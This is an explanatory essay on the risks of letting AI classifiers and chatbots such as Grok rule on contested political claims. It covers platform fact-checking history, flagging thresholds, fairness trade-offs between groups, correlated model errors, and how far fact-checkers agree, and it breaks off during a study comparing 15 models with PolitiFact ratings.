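# Risks of delegating contested political truth judgments to AI classifiers

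## How a machine comes to rule on a disputed claim

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether public claims are true. It began as an aid to journalists, and social media companies adopted it in the late 2010s to find false posts and slow their spread. Since 2025, users have also asked chatbots directly whether claims are true, very often about politics. Many political claims have a clear answer, but others are contested claims, which are factual claims that informed people disagree on because the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. A classifier is a system that sorts claims into "true", "false" or some grade in between, whether it is a small model built for that job or a general chatbot with a prompt. The category it assigns to a claim is its verdict.

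In June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, claimed it was real footage from Tel Aviv, and challenged doubters to ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, counted 353 requests under the post and 312 replies from Grok. The replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been damaged, others confirmed it, and a few placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31 percent of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport.

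The video was fake, so Grok's replies could be checked against a right answer, and they were often wrong. A claim about the effects of a tax cut goes through the same steps, but there may be no agreed answer to check the reply against.

### From a post to a verdict

The question "Is this true?" leaves open which claim to check. The airport post made at least two claims, that the footage was genuine and that it showed Tel Aviv, and a reply could address either. Professional fact-checkers decide which claim they are checking before they look anything up. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 121 works, describes a professional routine of nine stages, one of which is to write the claim in a checkable form that specifies the population, period and measure. Automated systems largely omit that stage. The omission matters a good deal in politics, where a claim such as "Crime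 is up under this mayor" may be true of car theft since last year but false of murder since the mayor took office. A system that picks one reading without saying so has made much of the decision before examining any evidence.

Next, the system gathers evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a retriever picks the most relevant documents from a collection and a verifier reads them alongside the claim. Relevant documents can still mislead. DFRLab found that when users asked Grok about a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it relied on accurate but unrelated news reports of Iranian strikes and concluded that the footage looked real.

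The document needed to check a claim is often out of reach or does not exist yet. Renée DiResta, a researcher who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI system to draft corrections during the 2026 US midterm campaign. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and that officials may explain an incident on Facebook or X, where a person can read the explanation but the bot may not be able to. With a fresh rumour, somebody who knows the circumstances has to investigate first, and a better model would not help much with that. A published correction does not always fix the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put false claims to several chatbots and got misinformation back both before and after its own articles on those claims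 appeared.

The verifier then chooses a verdict, usually from three: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. A claim with good evidence on both sides has no category of its own. Human fact-checkers' scales are finer but have a similar gap. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, fact-checkers who work with the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, choose among False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. None of these ratings means that experts disagree. Automated verdicts also tend to come without a record of which document they were based on or what would have changed them, so a confident mistake looks the same as a correct answer, as Kekatos and colleagues point out.

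The consequences of a verdict depend on who asked for it. A platform can attach a warning notice to the post, show it to fewer people, or remove it. Meta reserves removal for a few cases, such as falsehoods likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to suppress voting. Demotion is more common. Lyons (2018), writing in *Hard Questions* as a Facebook product manager, said it reduced future views by more than 80 percent on average. Pages that repeatedly shared false stories also lost the ability to earn money on the platform. A chatbot's reply triggers none of these measures and is visible only to people who scroll down the thread, while the post keeps circulating.

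### Three machines and four terms

Software can enter this process in quite different roles, and people tend to call all of them "AI fact-checking".

A trained classifier learns from examples, each with a label, which is the verdict that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. In 2018 Facebook's model learned from articles that fact-checkers had already reviewed, and it only helped pick out new ones for them to check. Meta has more recently said that it may show a post lower in people's feeds if its systems predict that the post is misinformation, even before a human has reviewed it. The systems base this prediction on signals such as readers' reactions and the post's resemblance to past cases, rather than on an investigation of the claim itself.

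A matching system has the narrower job of finding copies of a post that a human has already ruled on. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes an image matcher that could recognise a debunked picture even if it had been cropped, blurred or screenshotted. It also describes models that looked for the same claim in different words, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". Facebook sent those looser matches back to the fact-checkers. Meta still generally limits automatic notices to identical or nearly identical posts, because a small change of wording can turn a false claim into a true one. As long as the matches stay close, the software decides only whether two posts are the same and leaves people to decide whether the claim is true.

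A chatbot can judge a claim without an earlier human verdict. It composes an answer on request from what it learned in training and whatever it retrieves at that moment. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between March and May 2025. About 18 percent of the prompts were requests to verify something, and 38 percent of all exchanges touched on politics. Most replies reached small audiences, so one bad answer does less damage than one bad demotion. But there are so many answers, and two people who ask the same question may get opposite ones.

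All of these systems make two types of error. A false positive is a true claim that the system flags as false, and a false negative is a false claim that it leaves unflagged. The number of each also depends on the base rate, which is the share of a group's posts that are false. If 10 of a group's 100 posts are false, its base rate is 10 percent. Even a perfect judge would flag a larger share of posts from a group with a higher base rate, so a difference in flags does not by itself prove bias. But measuring any of these quantities requires knowing which claims are false, and that is what people disagree about when a claim is contested.

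### Three kinds of dispute

When people say that a political claim is "disputed", they may mean any of three things.

The dispute may be about values, as with whether the United States should have a single-payer health system. Diana Hess, who studies how schools teach political controversy, uses this as an example of a policy question in a talk reported by TIE, a publication for international schools. Facts about cost and waiting times are relevant, but two people could agree on all of those facts and still vote differently because one cares more about equal access and the other about choice.

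Or the evidence may be ambiguous. Economists have studied for decades how many jobs a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, using good data and different methods, and they still reach different answers. The evidence is also ambiguous on whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory leak.

A claim may also be disputed because one camp rejects clear evidence. In July 2026, after a televised address by President Trump, a conservative influencer demanded that Grok accept that the 2020 election "was stolen". Grok refused, replying that "speeches don't rewrite certified history", according to Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026). Every state had certified its result, and dozens of lawsuits had failed to overturn the outcome.

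Only the minimum-wage question is a factual dispute that the evidence leaves open. A careful person who read everything could reach either conclusion, so a good judge would describe the state of the evidence. The health-care question is about values, which no amount of reading will settle, and a good judge would decline to call an answer to it true or false. The election question is factual, and a good judge would answer it directly because the evidence settles it, even though millions of people disagree about the answer.

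That rule is hard to apply because people who disagree about a claim can also disagree about which kind of claim it is. People who believe that the 2020 election was stolen, for example, do not think they are rejecting clear evidence. They think the evidence is murky, or that the institutions that produced it are corrupt.

Philosophers of education have studied this problem because teachers must decide which questions to present as open. Michael Hand proposed in 2008 that a question counts as controversial only if reason permits more than one answer to it, and he addresses later objections to this test in *Revisited* (2026). Hess puts more weight on agreement. In an interview with Kappan, an education magazine, she defined settled issues as those with "broad-based agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted". The two tests usually give the same result, but they may differ on the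 2020 election. The matter is closed under Hand's test, while under a test of agreement it depends on whose agreement counts, since many Republican voters dispute the result. Emily Robertson, in a taxonomy summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, usefully separates disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. One could count only the experts' agreement, but that will not persuade anyone who objects to the experts themselves.

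Hand's test seems the better guide for a machine that rules on facts, because a test based on agreement would let any sufficiently large and determined group reopen any question. But Hand's test requires the machine to be right about the evidence. Open questions can also become settled as studies accumulate, and questions that looked settled can reopen, so a model's training data may reflect the state of the evidence a year or two earlier.

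A single post can also mix a value judgment with an empirical claim, as in "The tax cut was a giveaway to the rich and it never paid for itself." Meta's rules try to separate the two. They exempt opinion and politicians' speech from fact-checking, but Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* adds that content presented as opinion may still get a rating if it rests on false information. Somebody therefore has to decide where the opinion stops. Lyons conceded in 2018, when trained journalists were making that decision, that the line between misinformation and opinion or satire could be a fine one. A classifier that returns only "false" also draws that line, but nobody can see where.

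### Who has done the judging

Facebook started its fact-checking programme in December 2016 and left the verdicts to independent organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body. By mid-2018 it had 25 partners in 14 countries, but they could not keep up. Checking a single claim could take hours or days, and by then copies had spread elsewhere, so the company invested in matching. Between March 2020 and the US election that November, Facebook showed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content viewed in the US. The warnings were based on human judgments, which software had applied to many more posts. The programme faced accusations of bias throughout, and Lyons openly wondered whether any set of fact-checkers could be widely recognised as objective.

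Twitter instead began a pilot in January 2021 of what is now Community Notes. Volunteers write corrections, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, later renamed it X, and laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Community Notes then became the platform's main fact-checking system.

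Meta followed on January 7, 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States and adopt notes on X's model. Writing for one of the dropped partners, Sanders and Catalanello (2025) report in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* that Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory and a wish to return to "free expression". The programme continued outside the United States.

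Two months later X let any user call Grok into a thread, and requests for fact-checks soon reached hundreds of thousands. Community Notes activity fell over the same period. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that found note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all dropped below their projected trend in the three months after Grok's arrival. The projection uses only three months of earlier data, so the finding is weak evidence that Grok caused the decline.

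X then brought AI into Community Notes, admitting the first AI writer in September 2025. AI writers produced about 11 percent of the visible notes that December. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were producing 50.3 percent, by Indicator's count. The accounts' operators were anonymous at the time, but the largest operator has since turned out to be X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the Community Notes team, reports that the team's own system wrote 52 percent of the notes shown on X in June 2026. The system runs on Grok models and posts through several accounts.

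### How things stand in late 2026

Meta still works with professional fact-checkers in much of the world, but in the United States it has replaced them with Community Notes. On September 9, 2026, it began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It aims to end fact-checking there too, but gave no date. Its Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, objected that notes are no substitute for fact-checking and often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

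Meta defends the change by citing volume. It told Indicator that notes now reach twice as many posts a day as the old programme did, and it counts 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the United States. That is 0.036 published notes per contributor, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). The share of fact-checked posts that get notes is more informative. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The rate on X was 20.5 percent. Meta replies that its system is new. One agency's choice of posts is a limited sample, but the low overlap suggests that volunteers and professionals are not checking the same things.

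On X, humans still decide which notes appear, but AI does much of the work before that point. In June 2026, 42 percent of the posts that carried a helpful note had notes from AI writers only. Grok and the notes system have also begun to influence each other. According to Miller and colleagues, when a user asks "@grok is this true?" under a post, X counts the question as a sign that the post may need a note, which helps put the post in the queue for AI writers. A Grok model may then draft the note. In the airport case, Grok cited the note under the video 67 times as evidence that the footage was fake, and its accuracy improved. People had written that note, since AI writers did not yet exist. If Grok still relies on notes in this way, some of its answers now rest on text that another Grok model wrote and human raters approved.

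## What error rates mean when the correct answer is disputed

A classifier can seldom establish for certain whether a claim is false. At best it estimates the probability that it is, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the platform acts. The standard way to decide is to compare the expected harm of flagging the claim with the expected harm of leaving it alone.

### How sure a system should be before it flags

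Let p be the probability that the claim is false, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the platform flags the claim, there is a 1 − p chance that the claim was true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the platform leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

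Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for classifiers in general, and noted that the costs need not be in money. Only their ratio matters. If flagging a true claim costs 9 and missing a false one costs 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A claim that is 80 percent likely to be false should then stay up, because flagging it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and leaving it has an expected cost of 0.8. With the costs reversed, the threshold drops to 0.1 and the platform should flag many claims that are probably true. That is less strange than it sounds. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. (The rule covers only two actions, and so leaves out the option of declining to give a verdict.)

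The harm done by a false positive or a false negative depends on the case. A mistaken removal does more damage than a mistaken notice beside the post, so removal calls for a higher threshold. Missing a false claim about the date of an election is worse than missing one about a senator's golf score. Ordinary people seem to reason this way. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a survey experiment in which 2,564 respondents were more willing to remove a post when its consequences were severe.

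Political opponents may also weigh the harms of errors differently even when they agree on the facts. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed headlines to 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had established each headline as false. The probability of favouring removal was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Some respondents still believed the headlines, but the partisan gap over removal was about as wide among those who agreed that the headlines were false. Party loyalty had a smaller effect. Democrats were somewhat less willing to remove false headlines that suited their own side (0.64) than those that did not (0.75), while Republicans made no such distinction.

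The simple formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm, so it does not fit someone who regards removing even a false headline as censorship. Elkan's general version replaces C_FN with the harm of missing a falsehood minus the harm of catching it. If a person thinks that catching it is no better than missing it, that difference is zero or less, and no probability is high enough to justify removal. A platform that sets a threshold therefore takes a position in a political dispute, even if its probabilities are perfect.

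A classifier's probabilities are seldom perfect. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that the threshold relies on accurate probabilities, and a score that is accurate in one setting can mislead in another. Suppose a model learned from a collection in which half the claims were false, as might happen if fact-checkers had picked claims that looked suspicious. In that collection, nine in ten claims with a score of 0.9 are false. Elkan derived the correction for a new base rate, assuming that true and false claims otherwise look the same in both places. In a stream of posts where 10 percent are false, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 50 percent, and where 4 percent are false, it corresponds to 27 percent. A platform that compared the uncorrected score with a threshold of 0.9 would flag far too many posts.

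### Equal error rates, unequal flags

Base rates also complicate any comparison between groups. Suppose two groups of users post 10,000 items each, and 10 percent of group A's posts and 4 percent of group B's are false. The same classifier catches 90 percent of the false posts in each group and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 1,000 | 400 |
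| True posts | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| False posts flagged | 900 | 360 |
| True posts flagged | 450 | 480 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 840 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 57% |

Both groups have grounds for complaint. Group A gets 61 percent more flags than group B, but most of group B's flags are wrong, while two-thirds of group A's are right. The classifier flags the same share of true posts in both groups, and the same share of false posts in both groups. The whole difference comes from the base rates, because group B has fewer false posts and so mistakes make up more of its flags. Whether real political camps differ in this way is a separate, empirical question.

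Could the platform make the flags equally reliable for both groups? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that shows the price. Let b be a group's base rate, FPR the share of its true posts that the classifier flags, FNR the share of its false posts that the classifier misses, and PPV the share of its flags that are right. Then

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

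To reduce the share of group B's flags that are wrong to 33 percent while still catching 90 percent of its false posts, the classifier would have to flag only 1.9 percent of group B's true posts, or 180 instead of 480. A true post from group A would then be 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one from group B, which would give group A a serious new complaint.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, and an equally reliable rating must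 produce different error rates when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for systems that output probabilities. It considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires scores to match actual frequencies in each group, so that 30 percent of the posts with a score of 0.3 are false. The second requires true posts to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for false posts. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates of false posts or the system predicts perfectly.

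The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of a group's true posts and y the average score of its false ones. Calibration makes the average score over all the group's posts equal to its base rate b, so

b = (1 − b)x + by, and therefore x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b).

If x and y are the same for both groups, b must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect system, where x is 0, y is 1 and the left-hand fraction is undefined. The suspicious post that scored 0.9 shows the same conflict. Suppose true posts look alike in both groups, and false ones do too. A calibrated system must then give that post a 50 percent chance of being false if it comes from group A and 27 percent if it comes from group B, which many people would call judging a post by its author's politics.

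Near-equality does not avoid the problem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result. It applies to human judges as well as software. So neither a higher number of flags on one side nor a higher share of wrong flags establishes political skew. These figures don't rule out skew either, because a skewed classifier may also face groups with different base rates.

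### One mistake on every copy

An error rate also doesn't show how the errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 people post the same true claim. If 1,000 moderators review one copy each, and each independently and wrongly flags 5 percent of true posts, about 50 copies are flagged and 950 stay up. If a single model reviews all the copies and its verdict depends only on the wording, it flags either none of them or all 1,000. Over many claims the model may have the same 5 percent error rate, but each of its mistakes removes every copy of a claim. Matching software comes very close to this, because it applies one verdict to every copy it finds. Chatbots are less uniform. Grok, for example, gave contradictory replies about the airport video.

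Algorithmic monoculture is the widespread use of one model or of very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Which claims a model gets wrong can depend largely on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained detectors of toxic language several times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting point. About 30 percent of the texts could get a different decision depending on the seed. The study tested judgments of toxicity rather than truth, and its models were small by current standards. But a platform normally runs one version, so its users never learn that an equally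 good version would have decided otherwise. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) argues that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong anybody, but that it becomes a moral problem when the same system makes the same decision everywhere, because the person it harms has nowhere else to go. Using one system everywhere does have an advantage, since a single correction fixes every copy.

An obvious remedy is to take a vote among several models, but voting helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and all of them err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and eventually approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. But voters who never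 influence each other can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they often share evidence, concepts and methods, so misleading evidence misleads them together. Human moderators who use the same rulebook and read the same newspapers have this problem too.

Language models' errors appear to be strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a choice much like a fact-checking verifier's. Such a panel is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.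 The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best single member 71.8 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. By Kohli's estimate, panels of ten human annotators were worth four to six votes. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

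Mixing models from different developers does not do much to reduce shared errors either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted the false claims that both accepted. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). Yet both models still accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in different-family pairs, against 9.8 percent in same-family pairs, and under a second way of reading the verdicts, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as whether the models came from different families.

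*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether models agree more than they should, since independent judges will also fail together on hard questions. When the researchers allowed for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard whenever every model makes the same mistake on it, and they say they cannot tell whether difficulty or shared error explains the correlation. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. That seems the better evidence that models share errors of their own. A more varied set of models can help only with errors that come from the models rather than from the question.

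### Why a wrong flag can be hard to discover

When moderators treat copies of a claim differently, people can notice the inconsistency and ask about it, but they don't have that clue when every copy gets the same verdict. Demotion also shrinks the audience that might find the mistake. If one reader in 10,000 has evidence that would vindicate a claim and is willing to post it, a claim seen by 20,000 people has an 86 percent chance of reaching at least one such reader. Cutting views by 80 percent, roughly what Facebook reported for demotion, leaves 4,000 views and a 33 percent chance. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but demotion reduces the chance of correction wherever correction depends on readers. Journalists and researchers may also lose interest in a question that looks settled.

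Falsehoods that the system misses stay in public view, where opponents can find and publicise them. A platform that learns of its errors mainly from complaints and press coverage will therefore tend to notice its false negatives and overlook its false positives, and may conclude that it should flag more posts. If engineers use past verdicts as labels, they also train the next classifier to repeat these errors. Outside reviewers could break this loop by judging a random sample of flagged posts, including those that nobody complained about. The loop is probably weaker for visible notices than for quiet demotion, because authors and readers can object to a notice they see, and attempts at suppression sometimes draw attention to a claim.

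John Stuart Mill made a more general form of this worry central to *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that if a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct their error. If it is false, they lose a livelier understanding of why the accepted view is right, since nobody has to defend it any more. Most often, he thought, the opinion is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Mill also considered the objection that governments, like everybody else, must act on their best judgment. He replied that people may rely on a belief when critics have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but that preventing critics from trying removes this reason for confidence. On this view, a classifier that learns the current consensus and then suppresses dissent weakens the grounds for trusting that consensus.

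Unchecked falsehoods do harm while people are still discussing them. A voter who misses an election because of a false post about the polling date cannot vote when the correction arrives the next day. Mill accepted a roughly similar limit on free speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument for free speech also depends on people hearing both sides, which a feed that ranks posts by engagement does not guarantee. Most respondents in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. But they were judging posts about election denial, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change denial, so their answers are little guide to what people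 would prefer when the evidence on a claim is open.

Mill's argument is a reason to raise C_FP when setting the threshold, because a mistaken removal harms everyone who might have learned from the claim as well as the person who posted it. His argument is strongest for contested claims, where mistakes are more likely and further discussion has most to add. The argument from harm is a reason to raise C_FN, especially when the damage is quick and the evidence is settled.

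### What accuracy measures without an agreed answer

These calculations assume that somebody can count the errors. Researchers do this by comparing a system's verdicts with a set of labels, and accuracy is the share that match. A matching verdict on the fake airport video is correct, but a matching verdict on how a minimum-wage rise affects jobs only agrees with what a particular fact-checker or panel concluded.

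In a hypothetical test of 100 claims, 60 are settled and 40 are contested. Two competent labellers agree on every settled claim and give opposite verdicts on every contested one. A model that gets every settled claim right and matches the first labeller on every contested claim scores 100 percent against the first set of labels and 60 percent against the second. On the 40 contested claims, both scores measure only agreement with a labeller. Real labellers would disagree on fewer claims, but on each of those the score would still measure only agreement with a labeller.

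Changing the labels can also make an even-handed classifier look biased. If 500 of group A's 1,000 "false" posts repeat a single contested claim, and the classifier flagged 450 of them, a critic who believes the claim will count those 450 flags as mistakes. By that count, 67 percent of group A's flags are wrong instead of 33 percent, the classifier wrongly flags 9.5 percent of group A's true posts against 5 percent of group B's, and group A's base rate falls from 10 percent to 5. The critic and an observer who rejects the claim will look at the same flags and disagree about whether group A shares more falsehoods or the classifier is biased. If the evidence leaves the claim open, neither can prove the other wrong. Collecting more posts would not help, because each observer would label the new posts in the same way. Calibration would not help either, because checking whether 70 percent of claims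 with a score of 0.7 are false requires knowing which of those claims are false.

Taking labels from a crowd or from another model does not settle which answer is correct. Kohli used the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, but acknowledges that where the annotators were divided, this may be only the most popular reading. A model is an even worse source. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key, weaker models that shared its mistakes scored too high, and stronger models lost points for correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong. Even unanimity among models is hard to interpret. *When LLMs Agree, Are They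 Right?* (2026) describes a science question that all four models answered with D, although the official answer was B. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever one is true. The test would work on political claims too, since a model should not accept both that a law reduced employment and that it did not. But a model that always accepts one camp's version and rejects the other's would pass the test, because it never contradicts itself.

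## Tests of model verdicts on political claims

Most tests of AI fact-checking take their labels from professional fact-checkers, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often fact-checkers agree with one another. Scholars were debating how often they agree well before anyone used chatbots to check facts.

### How far fact-checkers agree

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler objected that fact-checkers give one rating to statements that contain several facts and rate predictions before anybody can know the outcome. In their view, both habits assume that political facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for real debate about them. Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also treated agreement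 among fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias would explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

Uscinski was right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The nine models in Kohli's panel were sometimes unanimous and wrong, and people can be too. Disagreement is more informative, because if two careful fact-checkers rate the same statement differently, either one of them has made a mistake or the statement allows more than one reading.

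Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, looked for such cases by comparing the Washington Post's Fact Checker with PolitiFact, an American outlet that rates claims on six grades from True to Pants on Fire. Only one statement in ten had a rating from both. The two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". An economics blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), quotes an earlier draft that put their overall agreement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered well below what social scientists accept when they code data. Kappa removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

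κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. The correction matters when most verdicts are the same. Two people who each called 90 percent of claims false at random would agree 82 percent of the time, so if they actually agreed 91 percent of the time, kappa would be only 0.5.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used software to find claims checked by both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checker, in more than 22,000 articles the two outlets published between 2016 and 2022. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, 69.6 percent had the same rating at both outlets. The researchers read the other 228 and judged only one to be a true contradiction. They attributed 98 of the differences to the rating scales and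 59 to emphasis. In another 57, the outlets had checked slightly different claims, and most of the rest differed because of timing.

Fact-checkers can agree on the facts and still rate a claim differently because they emphasise different things. In 2022 a rumour spread that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Their salaries had not changed since 2009, and Snopes rated the claim False. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because a spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The two outlets agreed that there had been no pay rise but differed over whether the office budgets made the rumour slightly less false. Most readers would not care about the difference, but a model that answered False would be marked wrong in a test that used PolitiFact's labels.

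That example also helps explain why agreement is higher at the ends of the scale. To rate a fabrication, a fact-checker only has to establish that the event never happened. PolitiFact's middle grades require more judgment. A Mostly True statement needs clarification, while a Half True statement leaves out important details, and a fact-checker can't determine from documents alone how important a detail is. Statements that combine a true fact with a false one also tend to get middle grades, which was part of Uscinski and Butler's complaint. The choice of statements probably matters too. Lim studied presidential candidates, who have good reasons to be vague, whereas Snopes also covers scams and miscaptioned pictures.

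The evidence on contested claims is limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Marietta and co-authors compared three fact-checkers on three subjects. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had addressed the influence of racism.

All these figures come from claims that fact-checkers chose to check, and they look for claims that seem doubtful. Lee and colleagues found that PolitiFact rated claims True or Mostly True in only 11 percent of its articles, compared with 29 percent at Snopes. Published ratings therefore cannot show how often a party makes false statements. If PolitiFact rates more of one party's claims false, that party may say more false things, or PolitiFact may have picked more doubtful statements from that party. The claims that two outlets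 both check are an even narrower selection, and nobody knows how often the outlets would agree on the rest.

### Fifteen models against PolitiFact

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's grades. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the models between July 2024 and March 2025. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six grades or "Not Enough Information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims from an archive covering 2007 to October 2024.

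Plain accuracy would flatter a model that kept repeating the commonest grade, so the researchers used a measure called macro F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the model's uses of that grade that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the average over the six grades. Suppose PolitiFact had rated 30 percent of the claims False. A model that always answered False would be right 30 percent of the time, but it would score 0.46 on that grade and zero on the other five, for a macro F1 of 0.08. Random guessing among the six grades would score at most about 0.17.

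Standard models that answered from memory scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did little better. Those that improved on the standard versions gained 0.06 on average, and one of Google's did slightly worse.

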